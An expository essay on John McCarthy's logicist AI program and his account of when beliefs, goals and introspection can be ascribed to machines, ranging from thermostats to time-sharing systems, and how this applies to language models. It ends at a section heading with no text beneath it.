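# Ascribing beliefs, intentions and introspection to machines: McCarthy's logicist program and its application to language models

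## Logicist AI and its two questions about machine minds

Logicist AI is an approach to artificial intelligence in which a program stores its knowledge as sentences of mathematical logic and decides what to do by drawing inferences from them. The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed it at a conference in Teddington, England, in December 1958 and developed it for decades. He called it "logical AI", but other researchers call its advocates logicists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* defends that label on the grounds that its advocates want to apply what the logician Alonzo Church called "the logistic method" to reasoning in many domains, whether or not they share the older logicist ambition of formalizing mathematics.

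A program of this kind has to deal with people and other machines, and sometimes it has to examine itself. McCarthy therefore took up two questions that philosophers had mostly asked about human beings: when an outside observer may say that a machine believes, wants or intends something, and what a machine must represent about its own mind to act well. In answering them, he had in mind programs whose memory a designer could read. Language models, the systems people now most often ask these questions about, have no such memory.

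### The 1959 proposal

In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy described a program called the advice taker. He had not built it, and he meant to formalize more of the design before programming began. A few programs already manipulated logical formulas, including Newell, Simon and Shaw's Logic Theory Machine, which proved theorems. In those programs the formulas were the subject matter, while the methods for finding a proof were written into the code. McCarthy wanted the methods expressed as sentences too, so that a person could improve the program by telling it things, without knowing much about how it worked inside. He defined a program as having common sense if it can draw, without prompting, a wide enough range of the conclusions that follow directly from its existing knowledge and what people tell it.

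The advice taker was to run in a cycle. A routine would take a list of premises and write down the conclusions that follow in one step. Some of these conclusions would be commands, which the program would obey, and one possible command was to run the routine again. McCarthy thought any intelligence would lie in the procedures that choose the premises, because deducing from everything in memory at once would take far too long.

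His worked example is a trip to the airport. Someone sits at a desk at home, the car is at home too, and the goal is to be at the airport. The facts go into memory by means of predicates, symbols for properties and relations that yield a sentence once names fill their places:

`at(I, desk)`

First-order logic adds connectives such as "and" and "if … then", variables that stand for objects, and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃). With these a single sentence can cover any number of cases. One of McCarthy's premises, in today's notation, lets the program conclude that a thing in the house is also in the county:

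`∀x ∀y ∀z (at(x, y) ∧ at(y, z) → at(x, z))`

The deduction then goes roughly as follows. Desk and car are both at home, and home is walkable, so I can walk from the desk to the car. Going to a place results in being there, so after the walk I am at the car. Home and airport are both in the county, and the county is drivable, so from the car I can drive to the airport. Joined together, the two actions lead from the desk to the airport. The last of the 17 premises turns this into motion: if x holds, and a plan that begins with action y leads from x to w, and w is wanted, then do y. The program derives

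`do(go(desk, car, walking))`

and sets off. McCarthy argued that 15 of the premises would already be in the memory of any machine that finds its way about as well as a person. The exceptions are the goal, `want(at(I, airport))`, and the present location, which a separate routine supplies.

In the discussion printed with the paper, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel assigned it to a proposed "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He observed that if `at` means being in the immediate neighbourhood of something, the rule above puts everything in the neighbourhood of everything. A better-chosen relation easily fixes this. His complaint that calling a taxi might be cheaper is more serious. Under the last premise, the program must take the first step of any plan that leads to the goal, with no comparison between plans, so a program that also had premises about taxis could derive orders both to walk to the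 car and to call a cab. Bar-Hillel also noticed that the example left out time. After the walk, memory holds both `at(I, desk)` and `at(I, car)`, and nothing marks the first as out of date.

### Situations and fluents

McCarthy and Hayes wrote *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969) partly to answer Bar-Hillel, whose objections to McCarthy's 1959 proposal included its philosophical presuppositions. The paper presents the situation calculus, a formalism based on situations. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe one completely, so a program holds only some facts about a situation and uses them to work out further facts about that situation and later ones.

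A fluent is anything whose value depends on the situation. Rain is an example:

`raining(x, s)`

This is true if it is raining at place x in situation s. In the same way `at(I, desk, s)` ties the location to one situation, and it stays true of that situation after the walk. An action leads from one situation to another, and the term `result(p, a, s)` names the situation that comes about when person p does a in s. If p stands at a safe in situation s with a key k that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that follows p's using the key:

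`has(p, k, s) ∧ fits(k, safe) ∧ at(p, safe, s) → open(safe, result(p, opens(safe, k), s))`

The notation also covers situations that never occur. McCarthy and Hayes imagine a Mr. Smith who is offered $250 for his car. The situation in which he accepts is only partly defined, since his mood and how soon he would get back to his office are undetermined. It is still defined well enough for him to decide to turn the offer down.

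### What could be stated and what can be found out

McCarthy and Hayes split the problem of building an intelligent machine into two parts. The heuristic part is searching for a solution. The epistemological part, which they thought was more neglected, is expressing facts in a form from which a solution follows. For this second part they needed a standard for judging representations of the world. They arrived at two, and a representation can meet one without meeting the other.

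A representation is metaphysically adequate if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts that interest us. A description of a gas by the position and velocity of every particle meets this standard. It could state all the facts, and the general theory of gases depends on it. A representation is epistemologically adequate for a person or machine if it can express, in practice, the facts that person or machine actually has. The particle description is not epistemologically adequate for us, because no one has ever measured those positions, and an engineer who knows something about a particular gas knows its pressure and temperature. It also has no practical way to say that John is at home or that dogs chase cats.

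Our knowledge of people is similarly incomplete. McCarthy (1990), in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, gives the example of a shop clerk. A customer knows almost nothing about the clerk's psychology, and a three-year-old does not even know what an employee is, yet both can predict that the clerk will take money for the goods and will protest if someone leaves without paying. A useful formalism must be able to represent this partial knowledge without the missing details. McCarthy and Hayes had already made this point about their own model of people as interacting automata, machines that pass through a finite number of states. Representing one person's knowledge might take 2 to the power of ten billion states, and nobody knows another person well enough to list them.

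In his 1977 lecture *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy proposed a test of whether a theory is adequate. He described a robot that stores its inputs as sentences in a database and adds other sentences only when they follow logically from those already there. Whenever the sentence "I should emit output X now" appears, the robot emits X. A theory is epistemologically inadequate if no program, however fast, could reach the goal by deductions from it. If the deductions exist but no program can find them at a reasonable speed, the problem is heuristic. McCarthy believed that most formalisms of the day were epistemologically inadequate.

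Two years later McCarthy applied the distinction to machines themselves. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he summed up his argument as the claim that an epistemologically adequate representation of facts about machines, especially future intelligent ones, needs mental concepts. One of his examples is a time-sharing system, the program that divides a large computer among many users. The complete program text and the contents of memory would determine what the system does next, but a technician who has to find out why a user's job will not run seldom has all of that available. She can still test a few guesses, often with little knowledge of the program's internals. For example, she might guess that the system believes this user has exhausted his quota, or that he has just had his turn. Such guesses use the word "believes" to state what a technician can find out about the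 system, much as an engineer uses "pressure" to state what he can find out about a gas.

### The observer's question and the designer's question

The technician faces the first of McCarthy's two questions, which is when an observer may rightly use a mental word to describe a machine. McCarthy illustrated it with a reservation program, asking whether a customer may say that the program knows he wants a seat to Boston and could give him one, but won't. In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes had sketched an approach to belief based on a rule, the belief predicate, that determines which sentences a machine counts as believing in each of its states. McCarthy later developed this rule in detail.

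A designer has a different problem, which is deciding what to put into the machine. McCarthy and Hayes included among these decisions what knowledge "about the system's own state of mind" to provide for. They included this because an intelligent program has to be able to determine whether it can work out how to do something or must get information from elsewhere, which requires some representation of what it knows. The advice taker already had a little of this self-knowledge. One of its sentences recorded what it wanted, and a routine was to inspect its main list of sentences and record, as another sentence, that the list contained only a want.

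For machines, the answers to the two questions can differ in both directions. The questions are easy to confuse because for people the answers usually agree: someone who believes that it is raining can generally also tell that they believe it. Suppose the time-sharing system also keeps a running total of each user's computing time and refuses a job when the total passes a limit. When Jones is over his limit and his job will not run, the technician may well say that the system believes Jones has used up his quota. The system holds only two numbers and an instruction to compare them. An observer can therefore ascribe the belief to the system, although its designer has given it neither a sentence expressing that belief nor any information about its own beliefs.

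Suppose a programmer adds a routine that stores the sentence "I believe that Jones has used up his quota" and reports it when the operator asks. By mistake, the scheduler consults a different table, in which Jones has hours left, and keeps running his jobs. The machine now has a sentence about its own mind, in a form that one of its routines can use. But a technician who wants to predict what will happen to Jones's next job should say that the system believes he has time left, not that it believes he has used up his quota.

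McCarthy chose the language for describing a machine's beliefs for the observer's convenience, and he expressly declined to assume that the machine contains sentences of that language. He could therefore ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat. For programs that do reason with stored sentences, he hoped that a good method of ascription would identify those sentences as the program's beliefs, and he admitted that it would be somewhat embarrassing if an entirely different set fitted as well or better. In the 1977 lecture he had also remarked that building a view of the world into a program does not enable the program to state that view. Many programs of the day treated history as a sequence of situations, but none could assert that history is such a sequence.

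In 1990 McCarthy distinguished four levels in how machines use logic. At the first, a machine uses no logical sentences, and whatever beliefs it has are implicit in its state, though an observer may still find it appropriate to ascribe beliefs and goals to it. Programs at the second level store sentences but draw conclusions from them by special-purpose rules. Programs at the third use first-order logic and proper deduction, but their axioms hold only within a narrow domain. The fourth level would be a stock of general facts about the world that any program could use. McCarthy called this level "still a goal", and in *Introduction* (1999), an overview of the concepts of logical AI, he conceded that neither its epistemological nor its heuristic problems had been solved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003), work in the spirit of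 his plan continues, mostly within knowledge representation.

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights so that the model predicts the next piece of a text, and further training usually makes it into an assistant or an agent. What it has learned about airports is spread across the weights, not stored as a list of sentences that a routine could search, extend or correct. Its current conversation and any notes it writes for itself do consist of sentences, but in ordinary language rather than formal logic, and how the model uses them depends on the weights.

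That places language models nearest to McCarthy's lowest level. He did not expect much from systems of this type. In *A Lot of Concepts*, the glossary that follows his 1999 overview, he wrote that to learn many important concepts a program "must have more than a set of weights". This was a poor forecast of what such systems could do, but his worry about representation still matters to anyone who ascribes beliefs to them. A language model has no list of sentences in memory where an observer could look up an ascribed belief, as the advice taker would have had.

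## When it is right to say that a machine believes something

McCarthy opens *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* with three standards for statements like "the machine believes the room is too cold". Such a statement is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps someone understand how the machine works, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. McCarthy thinks it is perhaps never logically required, even for people, but that a reasonably brief statement of what we actually know about a machine's state may need to ascribe mental qualities or "qualities isomorphic to them", which are qualities that stand in the same relations to one another. An engineer could say "registers" instead of "believes", but the concept would be the same if what the machine registers can be wrong and combines with its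 goals to produce action.

Ascribing a belief to a machine can be legitimate but of little use. According to McCarthy, ascribing mental qualities is most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, but most useful for things whose structure we know very incompletely. In *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (1983), he explains that he still started with simple machines, which we can also understand physically, because talk of beliefs would always seem mysterious if we used it only where we had no other description.

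In *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983), McCarthy uses the sentence "The dog wants to go out" to examine what information a mental statement expresses. The sentence is useful because it is connected with the dog's behaviour, its likely actions and its nervous system, and because it corresponds in an informative way to similar statements about people. It doesn't simply report one piece of behaviour, since an owner might gather it from scratching at the door, whining or a look. Nor is it a specific prediction or a statement about the dog's nervous system, which the speaker doesn't know enough about. The speaker also takes no position on whether the dog knows that it is a dog, or even knows that it wants to go out.

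McCarthy's notes give the example of a computer that "wants more paper" in its printer. The phrase is more than a longwinded way of saying that the printer is out of paper, because the computer may beep for paper early, if it expects a long job or if the competent operator is about to go off duty. It may also be wrong about how much paper is left. A user who doesn't know exactly what makes the computer beep is less likely to say something false with "wants more paper" than with "is out of paper".

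### Six reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program we can read

The hardest case for McCarthy is a program whose complete listing we have. The listing determines what the program will do in any environment, and we could find that out by simulating the two together, without any concept of belief. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* nevertheless gives six reasons for ascribing beliefs to it:

1. We usually can't observe the program's state at a given moment, even if we know the program. Beliefs and goals may be the easiest way to express the facts we can get about that state.
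2. A simulation may be a billion times too slow, and we may not know the starting conditions of the environment or the laws it follows. We may still be able to predict, without any computer, what a program with certain beliefs will do. This reason answers both the cost of computing and our ignorance of the program's surroundings.
3. Ascribing beliefs may let us derive general statements about the program's behaviour. No finite number of simulations would establish these, since each simulation covers only one case.
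4. The beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the details of the listing, which saves the reader effort.
5. The beliefs and goals are probably close to what the designer had in mind, so faults become cheaper to find. A person can often diagnose a fault as a false belief, and then read only enough of the program to see how the machine represents that belief and what caused it.
6. The difference between this program and another may be easiest to express as a difference in beliefs. This saves a comparison of the two listings, and it also works when the other program is hypothetical and has no listing.

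McCarthy calls all six reasons epistemological because they concern limits on what we can find out, predict and generalize. This holds even for the third reason, although a faster computer would not remove the need for general statements. Someone could in principle prove a general statement directly from the program text without mentioning beliefs, but ascribing beliefs offers an easier way to reach it.

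McCarthy compares ascription to the levels at which engineers describe a computer. They combine transistors into logic elements, and logic elements into a machine that obeys a set of instructions. Programmers then write in languages that hide the instructions. At each of these levels a person can ignore the one below, because the quantities at the higher level completely determine what happens there. McCarthy says mental descriptions of people are less complete, because we can't fully predict behaviour from what we observe at the mental level, even if the processes underneath are deterministic. Anyone who ascribes beliefs should therefore expect some predictions to fail even when the ascription is good.

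Programs will have to make ascriptions too. A program that plans trips must ascribe knowledge to travel agents and airline reservation computers to get information from them. McCarthy was less sure that it should ascribe knowledge to books. In 1979 he suggested ascribing "a passive form of knowledge" to them, but in the 1983 notes he observed that we say the schedule is in the airline guide, not that the guide knows the schedule.

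### Robots that know their own physics

McCarthy also imagined observers who know every physical law of their world, and he claimed that they would still need to ascribe beliefs. Their world is Life, a grid of cells invented by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is in state 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes or stays 1 if exactly three of its eight neighbours are in state 1, keeps its current state if exactly two are, and otherwise becomes or stays 0.

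Conway and Bill Gosper showed that patterns of cells in Life can reproduce themselves and can act as universal computers, which can run any program. McCarthy imagines many such patterns sharing the grid, programmed to study their world, communicate, and pursue goals together or in competition. He calls them Life robots.

A Life robot can know the physics of its world completely. If the starting state of the world is finite, the robot can have a full record of that too, so it can simulate as much history as it has room to store. But the simulation can never catch up with the present, because the robot is itself a pattern in the grid and needs many steps to compute a single step of the whole. No mathematical shortcut can work for every pattern either, because someone could then build a robot that used it to predict its own future and then did something else. McCarthy compares this argument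 to the proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

McCarthy concludes that a successful Life robot will need programs that ascribe purposes and beliefs to the other robots and predict their reactions by assuming they act in ways they believe will achieve their goals. He says he has no idea how to prove this. The argument about simulation supports only part of the claim. A robot can't compute exactly what the others will do, so it needs an approximate method, but ascribing beliefs and goals might not be the best one. For example, a robot could keep statistics on what others did in similar situations, and McCarthy gives no argument that this would work less well.

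McCarthy does argue that a robot could not work out the psychology of the others from the physics of Life alone, because there are infinitely many ways to build a robot from Life cells and the same physical rule governs them all. The robot would also need information about the world's starting state, unless its designer built the psychology in or the robot learned it from experience or from experiments on how cells make up robots. Humans are worse off, since we don't know the fundamental physics of our world and could not measure its state exactly if we did. McCarthy takes the example to suggest that any system that solves problems successfully must have much of the mental structure humans have, and that this structure is not an accident of evolution.

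### One quality at a time

None of these arguments depends on whether a machine has a mind. McCarthy (1983), in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, a draft for *Psychology Today*, explains why he doesn't begin with that question. If we defined having a mind to include most of the qualities of the human mind, the machines of his time would fail the definition. The inquiry would end there, and we would lose the help that our intuitive psychology can give us in understanding machines. In his notes for the article, he asked instead when it is useful to ascribe which mental qualities to which machines. He answered that it is useful when it lets us say something informative that we can't say as conveniently in another way.

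He therefore treated each quality separately. Machines, he wrote in 1979, have "rather varied little minds", and the few qualities we can legitimately ascribe differ from one machine to the next. His notes mention Mycin, a program that recommended treatments for bacterial infections but knew nothing about life, death, doctors or hospitals. A person with such gaps would be very strange, but the gaps are no reason to deny that Mycin had knowledge about infections.

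McCarthy was willing to ascribe some mental qualities even to primitive machines, but he wanted conservative criteria for ascribing any particular one. He refused to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities". In *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, McCarthy (2006) connects this policy with how AI researchers work. They design some very simple systems in terms of the beliefs they want them to have, and debug them by finding which of those beliefs are wrong. He also reports that the policy led to controversy with philosophers who think that only a system with a large set of mental qualities can have beliefs.

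### The thermostat

McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature and on when it is a degree below. Between those points it leaves the heat as it is. He ascribes to it one goal, that the room should be OK, and three possible beliefs: "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK". Each belief corresponds to certain states of the thermostat, which acts on the belief in a way that serves the goal.

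Someone could instead ascribe a belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. McCarthy thinks it is unclear which version is better in general. But when considering errors in the thermometer, he would ascribe beliefs about the actual temperature, because an error then appears as a false belief.

McCarthy gives the thermostat no other beliefs. It has none about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on. This last omission fits the mechanism, since in the middle range the heat may be either on or off while the thermostat "believes" that the room is OK. The thermostat also has no beliefs about its own beliefs, such as a belief that it believes the room is too hot.

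McCarthy also does not say that the thermostat understands the concept of "too cold". A person who understands the parts of the sentence "The room is too cold" can use "too cold" again to describe soup or a swimming pool. But the sentence's structure belongs to the language we use to describe the thermostat. The device has a state that we match with the whole sentence, and nothing in it corresponds to "too cold" alone.

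McCarthy admits that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he chose the example partly as a provocation. He finds one modest benefit in ascribing them, which is that the same three beliefs and one goal describe all thermostats, even though different models measure and represent temperature by different mechanisms.

In the 1983 drafts McCarthy found an ordinary use of the same idea in the instructions for an electric blanket. These warn users not to put the control on a radiator, because it will "think" the entire room is hot and make the bed too cold. On a cold window sill, it will "think" the room is cold and overheat the bed. A later draft, *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), argues that the manufacturer could have left off the quotation marks. McCarthy conceded that most people could have managed without the word "think", but he believed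 it would help some users. It lets them predict both faults from the single idea that the control is wrong about the room, without knowing how it senses heat.

McCarthy defends such trivial cases by comparing them with zero and one. Mathematicians have found that the number system is best understood with both included, even though someone could argue that numbers should start at two because we don't need to count when we have nothing or only one thing. He thinks a theory of mental qualities should likewise include its simplest cases, with a stone as zero and the thermostat as one.

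The comparison works only if there is a theory that covers the simple cases. Zero and one belong in the number system because the laws of arithmetic hold for them as well as for larger numbers. McCarthy described his 1979 paper as exploratory and regretted that it had no serious system of axioms. Without one, the comparison gives a reason to try including thermostats, but it can't establish that their beliefs are of the same kind as ours.

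McCarthy did not think that every machine has beliefs. *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) was his reply to the philosopher John Searle, who had dismissed the idea that thermostats have beliefs. In it, McCarthy denied holding that telephones, light switches and calculators believe things. He wrote that ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only where doing so is the best way to express what someone knows about it, and where the beliefs satisfy axioms like those he had sketched. A thermostat sometimes qualifies. For example, an adult can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The child can understand this using concepts he or she already has.

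A machine's complexity doesn't determine whether it is right to ascribe beliefs to it. In the 1979 paper McCarthy remarks that cars are more complex than thermostats, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars. He thinks the same may be true of a computer's basic hardware without its program. He doesn't explain why, but the standard in his reply to Searle suggests a reason. Drivers of the time could already describe what they knew about a car, such as that the tank was nearly empty or the battery flat, in plain physical terms. The driver, not the car, compared the state of the road with a destination and acted on the difference. A thermostat has a state that can be right or wrong about the room, and it controls the heat according to that state. There is more to describe when a program drives the car. In his 2006 paper McCarthy discussed driverless vehicles in a contest held by DARPA,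 an American defence research agency, and remarked that none of the programs knew it was one of 20 competitors.

### Diagnosing faults with mental words

Mental words are more useful when a system has several parts that can fail. In McCarthy's house, thermostats upstairs and downstairs signaled a central system to turn the flow of hot water to each area on or off, and another thermostat controlled when the furnace heated the water. One day it was too hot upstairs. The upstairs thermostat might have mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat might have mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; a controller had tried to turn off the water, but a valve was stuck.

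Each of these words points to a different repair. If a thermostat believed something false, the plumber should check how it senses temperature. "Tried" means that the controller gave the right command, and "couldn't" means that something after the command failed, in this case the valve, which needed replacing.

The same vocabulary describes what the system lacked. It couldn't turn off the water, but McCarthy sees no reason to say that it knew it couldn't. It therefore couldn't report the failure or allow for it. The family coped by turning everything off until the house had cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. The system was physically capable of doing this, he writes, but it didn't have the knowledge or the will. A more advanced system would know whether the actions it attempted had succeeded.

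McCarthy then supposes that someone has cut the wires from a thermostat to the furnace, so the thermostat can no longer affect the heat. He would still like to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because this may help a repairer see that the thermostat is working and the fault lies further along. He justifies this by distinguishing a broken temperature control system from a mere collection of parts. If we describe the device as a broken control system, we can say what it knows based on how the system works when intact. An observer who looked only at the thermostat's effect on the furnace would find no difference between a cold room and a hot one.

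The time-sharing system is closer to the cases where McCarthy expected ascription to matter most. When a job won't run, a technician guesses at the system's beliefs to find out why. People often use such systems for many years while continually making small changes, and those who fix the errors often didn't write the original program. One of McCarthy's hypotheses is that the system persistently believes the user has just run. Suppose it records when each user last had a turn and gives the next turn to whoever has waited longest. If a fault keeps resetting one user's record to the present, he will always appear to have just had a turn, and he will wait forever. A technician who suspects this false belief knows which record to look for before reading the scheduling program.

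An ordinary user can form similar hypotheses but may be unable to state them in physical terms. The user might guess that the system doesn't know they want to run a job, or that it tried to run the job and discovered that it was too big for the available memory. In the 1983 article, McCarthy says that the programmer who wrote the system might be able to translate these guesses into statements about the computer's memory, but most users could not, even if they were system programmers by profession.

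McCarthy imagined a future home climate controller that would know each family member's preferences and detect who was in the room. When several people were present, it would compromise, giving more weight to those it ranked higher in the family, partly by how loudly they spoke. Only a technical appendix in small print would explain all this. Someone in an uncomfortable room who hadn't read the appendix could still suspect that the controller had confused him with Grandpa, was keeping the room hot in case Grandpa came in, or had forgotten what he liked. A child could ask an adult to tell the controller that Grandpa wasn't there. McCarthy wrote that ascribing thoughts to machines is useful when no one, or only an expert, understands the machine physically.

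He also warned against ascribing too much. He still thought it silly to say "This terminal hates me" and hit it, and he warned that people easily fool themselves when they want to believe something. His rule in *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* was to ascribe no more mental qualities to a machine than its structure and behaviour warrant.

McCarthy didn't always find this rule easy to apply. In the later draft of *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, he first says that we need not ascribe to a bank's teller machine the thought that an account is empty, and should only treat it as if it knew such things, but later says that it has beliefs such as "There's enough money in the account". He also hesitated over whether to call American Express's billing system confused. The company had billed a colleague of his twice for the same flight, and when the colleague complained, it sent letters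 apologizing but also kept sending letters threatening to close his account. McCarthy wanted to call the system confused, but he thought the example doubtful because the exchange had taken months. The word would more obviously have been right, he thought, if his colleague had been at a terminal and one inquiry had produced the apology and the next the threat.

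## McCarthy's criteria for a good ascription of belief

McCarthy's rule was to ascribe no more to a machine than its structure and behaviour warrant, and following it requires a way to tell how much that is. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* he tried to supply one for belief. His definition is unusual in that an observer first proposes a complete account of what the machine believes, then uses the definition to criticize that account rather than to pick out the beliefs directly.

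### From one machine to every machine

The simplest case is a single machine whose structure we know. An observer can define a belief predicate, B(s, p), which is true if the machine in state s counts as believing the sentence p. For the thermostat, the predicate could be defined by a list with three entries. One entry would pair the sentence "The room is too cold" with the states in which the sensor reads at least a degree below the setting.

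McCarthy calls such a rule a first-order structural definition. It is structural because it refers to the machine's internal state and not to its behaviour. It is first-order because it relates individual states and sentences, not other predicates. He also calls it ad hoc, since the observer made it up for one machine.

The observer is free to choose the language of the sentences p. McCarthy noted that someone writing in English could systematically use French sentences as the objects of belief. For work in AI, he suggested excluding sentences that lead to paradox by referring to themselves, such as "The machine does not believe this sentence." That sentence is false if the machine believes it and true if the machine doesn't.

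McCarthy wrote that he didn't see how to give a general definition of belief for all machines, and thought it impossible. Such a definition would take the form B(W, M, s, p), where M is the machine and W is the world it is in. It would have to include W because the same mechanism can carry different information in different surroundings. If someone installs the thermostat in a fish tank, the state that used to go with "The room is too cold" now goes with a sentence about the water.

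McCarthy gave no proof, but in a draft called *Ascriptionism* (1983) he argued from the way people ascribe beliefs. A child says of his dog, "Fido thinks the bone is in my left hand." The child hasn't learned a rule of the form "X believes Y if and only if …", and adults don't have one either. When asked for one, they are puzzled at first and then give answers that are easily seen to be wrong. Whether a person ascribes a belief can even depend on details of how the question came up that the person later agrees are irrelevant. McCarthy concluded that researchers should study the central cases, where almost everyone agrees, and leave the borderline ones alone.

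This is good evidence that nobody uses a general definition. It is weaker evidence that none exists, and McCarthy conceded that people could follow a rule without having it represented in their heads. He found some support in the philosopher Donald Davidson, who had argued in 1973 that nobody could define the mental qualities of an artificial man in physical terms, even with full knowledge of how the man was built. McCarthy took Davidson's arguments to show that mental qualities have no first-order structural definitions, but he didn't think the arguments applied to a second kind of definition.

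### Definitions that judge other definitions

A second-order structural definition of belief is a predicate β(W, M, B) that is true if the first-order predicate B is a good notion of belief for machine M in world W.

Mathematicians define an ordering in much the same way. A relation is an ordering if nothing comes before itself and if, whenever x comes before y and y before z, x also comes before z. Alphabetical order and ordering by length both satisfy these conditions, even though they can put the same two words in opposite orders, but "rhymes with" does not. A proposed ordering of words can therefore be wrong, even though more than one is right.

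McCarthy calls B "good" if the beliefs it ascribes to M agree with our ideas of what M would believe, whether or not those beliefs are true. He points out that a second-order definition can't guarantee that any B will qualify, or that only one will. He also conjectures that many philosophical arguments against reducing mental concepts to physics are sketches of arguments that these concepts need second-order definitions. He wanted to support this with a theorem of logic showing that some second-order definitions can't be reduced to first-order ones, but he didn't have one.

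### Why behaviour is not enough

Many philosophers preferred to define mental qualities by how a system behaves or is disposed to behave. McCarthy saw the attraction of this approach, which doesn't require assuming internal states that science can't yet observe. But he objected that one mental quality may prevent another from producing any behaviour. As he puts it, "I may think you are thick-headed, but politeness may prevent my saying so."

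A behaviourist could repair the definition by adding "unless he is being polite". But politeness is also a mental quality, so it needs its own behavioural definition, with further exceptions. McCarthy thought that people could overcome particular difficulties like this one but that "an impression of vagueness remains".

McCarthy also imagined a determined behaviourist trying to understand an electronic computer. The behaviourist would fail if he tried to define each of its qualities separately by behaviour. He would have to postulate a memory, an arithmetic unit, a control structure and input and output devices all together before he could derive predictions and compare them with experiments.

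The argument McCarthy considered decisive for AI comes from how programs are designed. Programmers build mental qualities into a program to get the behaviour they want. They could get the same behaviour in other ways, and sometimes the program has the quality but the behaviour does not appear, so for a programmer the quality and the behaviour are different things.

McCarthy still relies on behaviour as evidence, but he uses it to judge a whole set of beliefs and goals rather than matching each belief to a piece of behaviour. For example, we can ascribe to someone the belief that you are thick-headed, even if they say nothing, if we also ascribe to them the goal of being polite.

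### The seven criteria

McCarthy writes Bel(s) for the set of all sentences that the machine believes in state s. He wants a belief predicate to meet the following conditions:

1. Bel(s) contains sufficiently "obvious" consequences of some of its members. If a robot believes that its desk is at home and that home is in the county, we expect it to believe that the desk is in the county.
2. Bel(s) changes in a reasonable way over time. New beliefs should be logical or plausible consequences of old ones, or come from outside, either as communications in some language or as observations. The set shouldn't change too rapidly.
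3. The beliefs are as consistent as possible. In logic a set of sentences is either consistent or it isn't, but McCarthy expected that we would sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent beliefs to machines and people. He thought we should at least be able to keep areas of consistency within them.
4. The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals. The observer treats some of the beliefs as goals by giving them the form "It would be good if …". The more behaviour the predicate accounts for in this way, the better. The observer should also treat changes inside the machine as changes in belief, as far as this is reasonable.
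5. If the machine makes assertions, they are among its beliefs, unless the observer ascribes to it a goal that involves lying. Ideally, the ascribed goals explain why it communicates what it does.
6. The beliefs sometimes include introspective ones, such as a belief that it doesn't know how to fly to Boston, or that it doesn't know what it wants in a certain situation.
7. The ascription is economical. The fewer beliefs it contains and the less they change, the better, as long as it still accounts for the machine's behaviour and internal changes.

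McCarthy states one case of the seventh condition exactly. Suppose that B₂ ascribes every belief that B₁ does, and some others:

`∀s ∀p (B₁(s, p) → B₂(s, p))`

If B₁ accounts for all the outputs and state changes that B₂ does, we should prefer B₁. Under this rule, we ascribe no beliefs to a stone, because it doesn't change or do anything that a belief could help to explain. McCarthy also prefers a predicate that covers a family of machines to one that covers a single machine.

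The fourth condition is what makes beliefs useful for prediction. *Ascriptionism* calls it the principle of rationality and notes that an observer must ascribe both beliefs and goals to apply it. This leaves the observer some freedom. If a robot with a low battery rolls away from its charger, the observer can say that it is wrong about where the charger is, or that it wants something else more than power. McCarthy therefore suggested that beliefs and goals may need to be defined together.

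Some of the conditions can also conflict. The first adds beliefs to the set and the seventh removes them, and McCarthy did not say how to weigh one against the other. He admitted that the criteria were vague and expected more thought to make them somewhat more precise, but he wanted them to stay "rather vague" so that they would fit a family of cases. He wrote that the vagueness would be bad if the criteria allowed widely different ascriptions to the same machine, or ascriptions far from our intuitions.

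### Two belief predicates for one thermostat

The thermostat is a small test of whether this happens. McCarthy gave two belief predicates for it, but he compared only one with his criteria, and only briefly. That predicate ascribes three beliefs about the room. He found that these beliefs are consistent, come from observation and lead to action that serves the ascribed goal. He also noted that the thermostat does no reasoning and communicates only commands. Most of the comparison below goes beyond what he wrote.

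| Criterion | "Too cold", "too hot", "OK" | Actual and desired temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious consequences | Little to add | Should also include "too cold" when the first temperature is well below the second |
| Reasonable change | Changes seldom, but turning the dial changes a belief about the room | Changes with every movement of the sensor; turning the dial changes only the belief about the desired temperature |
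| Consistency | One belief at a time | Two beliefs that can't conflict |
| Action that serves goals | Accounts for every signal to the furnace | Accounts for every signal, and also for movements of the sensor between signals |
| Assertions | None | None |
| Introspective beliefs | None needed | None needed |
| Economy | Three sentences | A sentence for every reading and every setting |

McCarthy's exact rule about economy nearly settles the matter. Once the temperature predicate includes obvious consequences such as "The room is too cold", it ascribes every belief that the simpler predicate does, and more. The rule would then favour the simpler predicate if both accounted for the same outputs and state changes. Both account for the same outputs, but the sensor also moves while the room stays within the OK range, and this movement is a change in belief only under the temperature predicate.

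Which predicate is more useful depends on what the observer has to explain. Suppose the room is at 17 degrees, someone has set the dial to 20, and the heat stays off. Under the simpler predicate, the thermostat believes that the room is OK. Under the other, it may believe that the room is at 20, which suggests a bad sensor, or that the room should be at 17, which suggests a fault in the dial. A repairer will want the second predicate, but the first is enough for someone who only wants to know when the heat comes on.

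### Does only one ascription fit?

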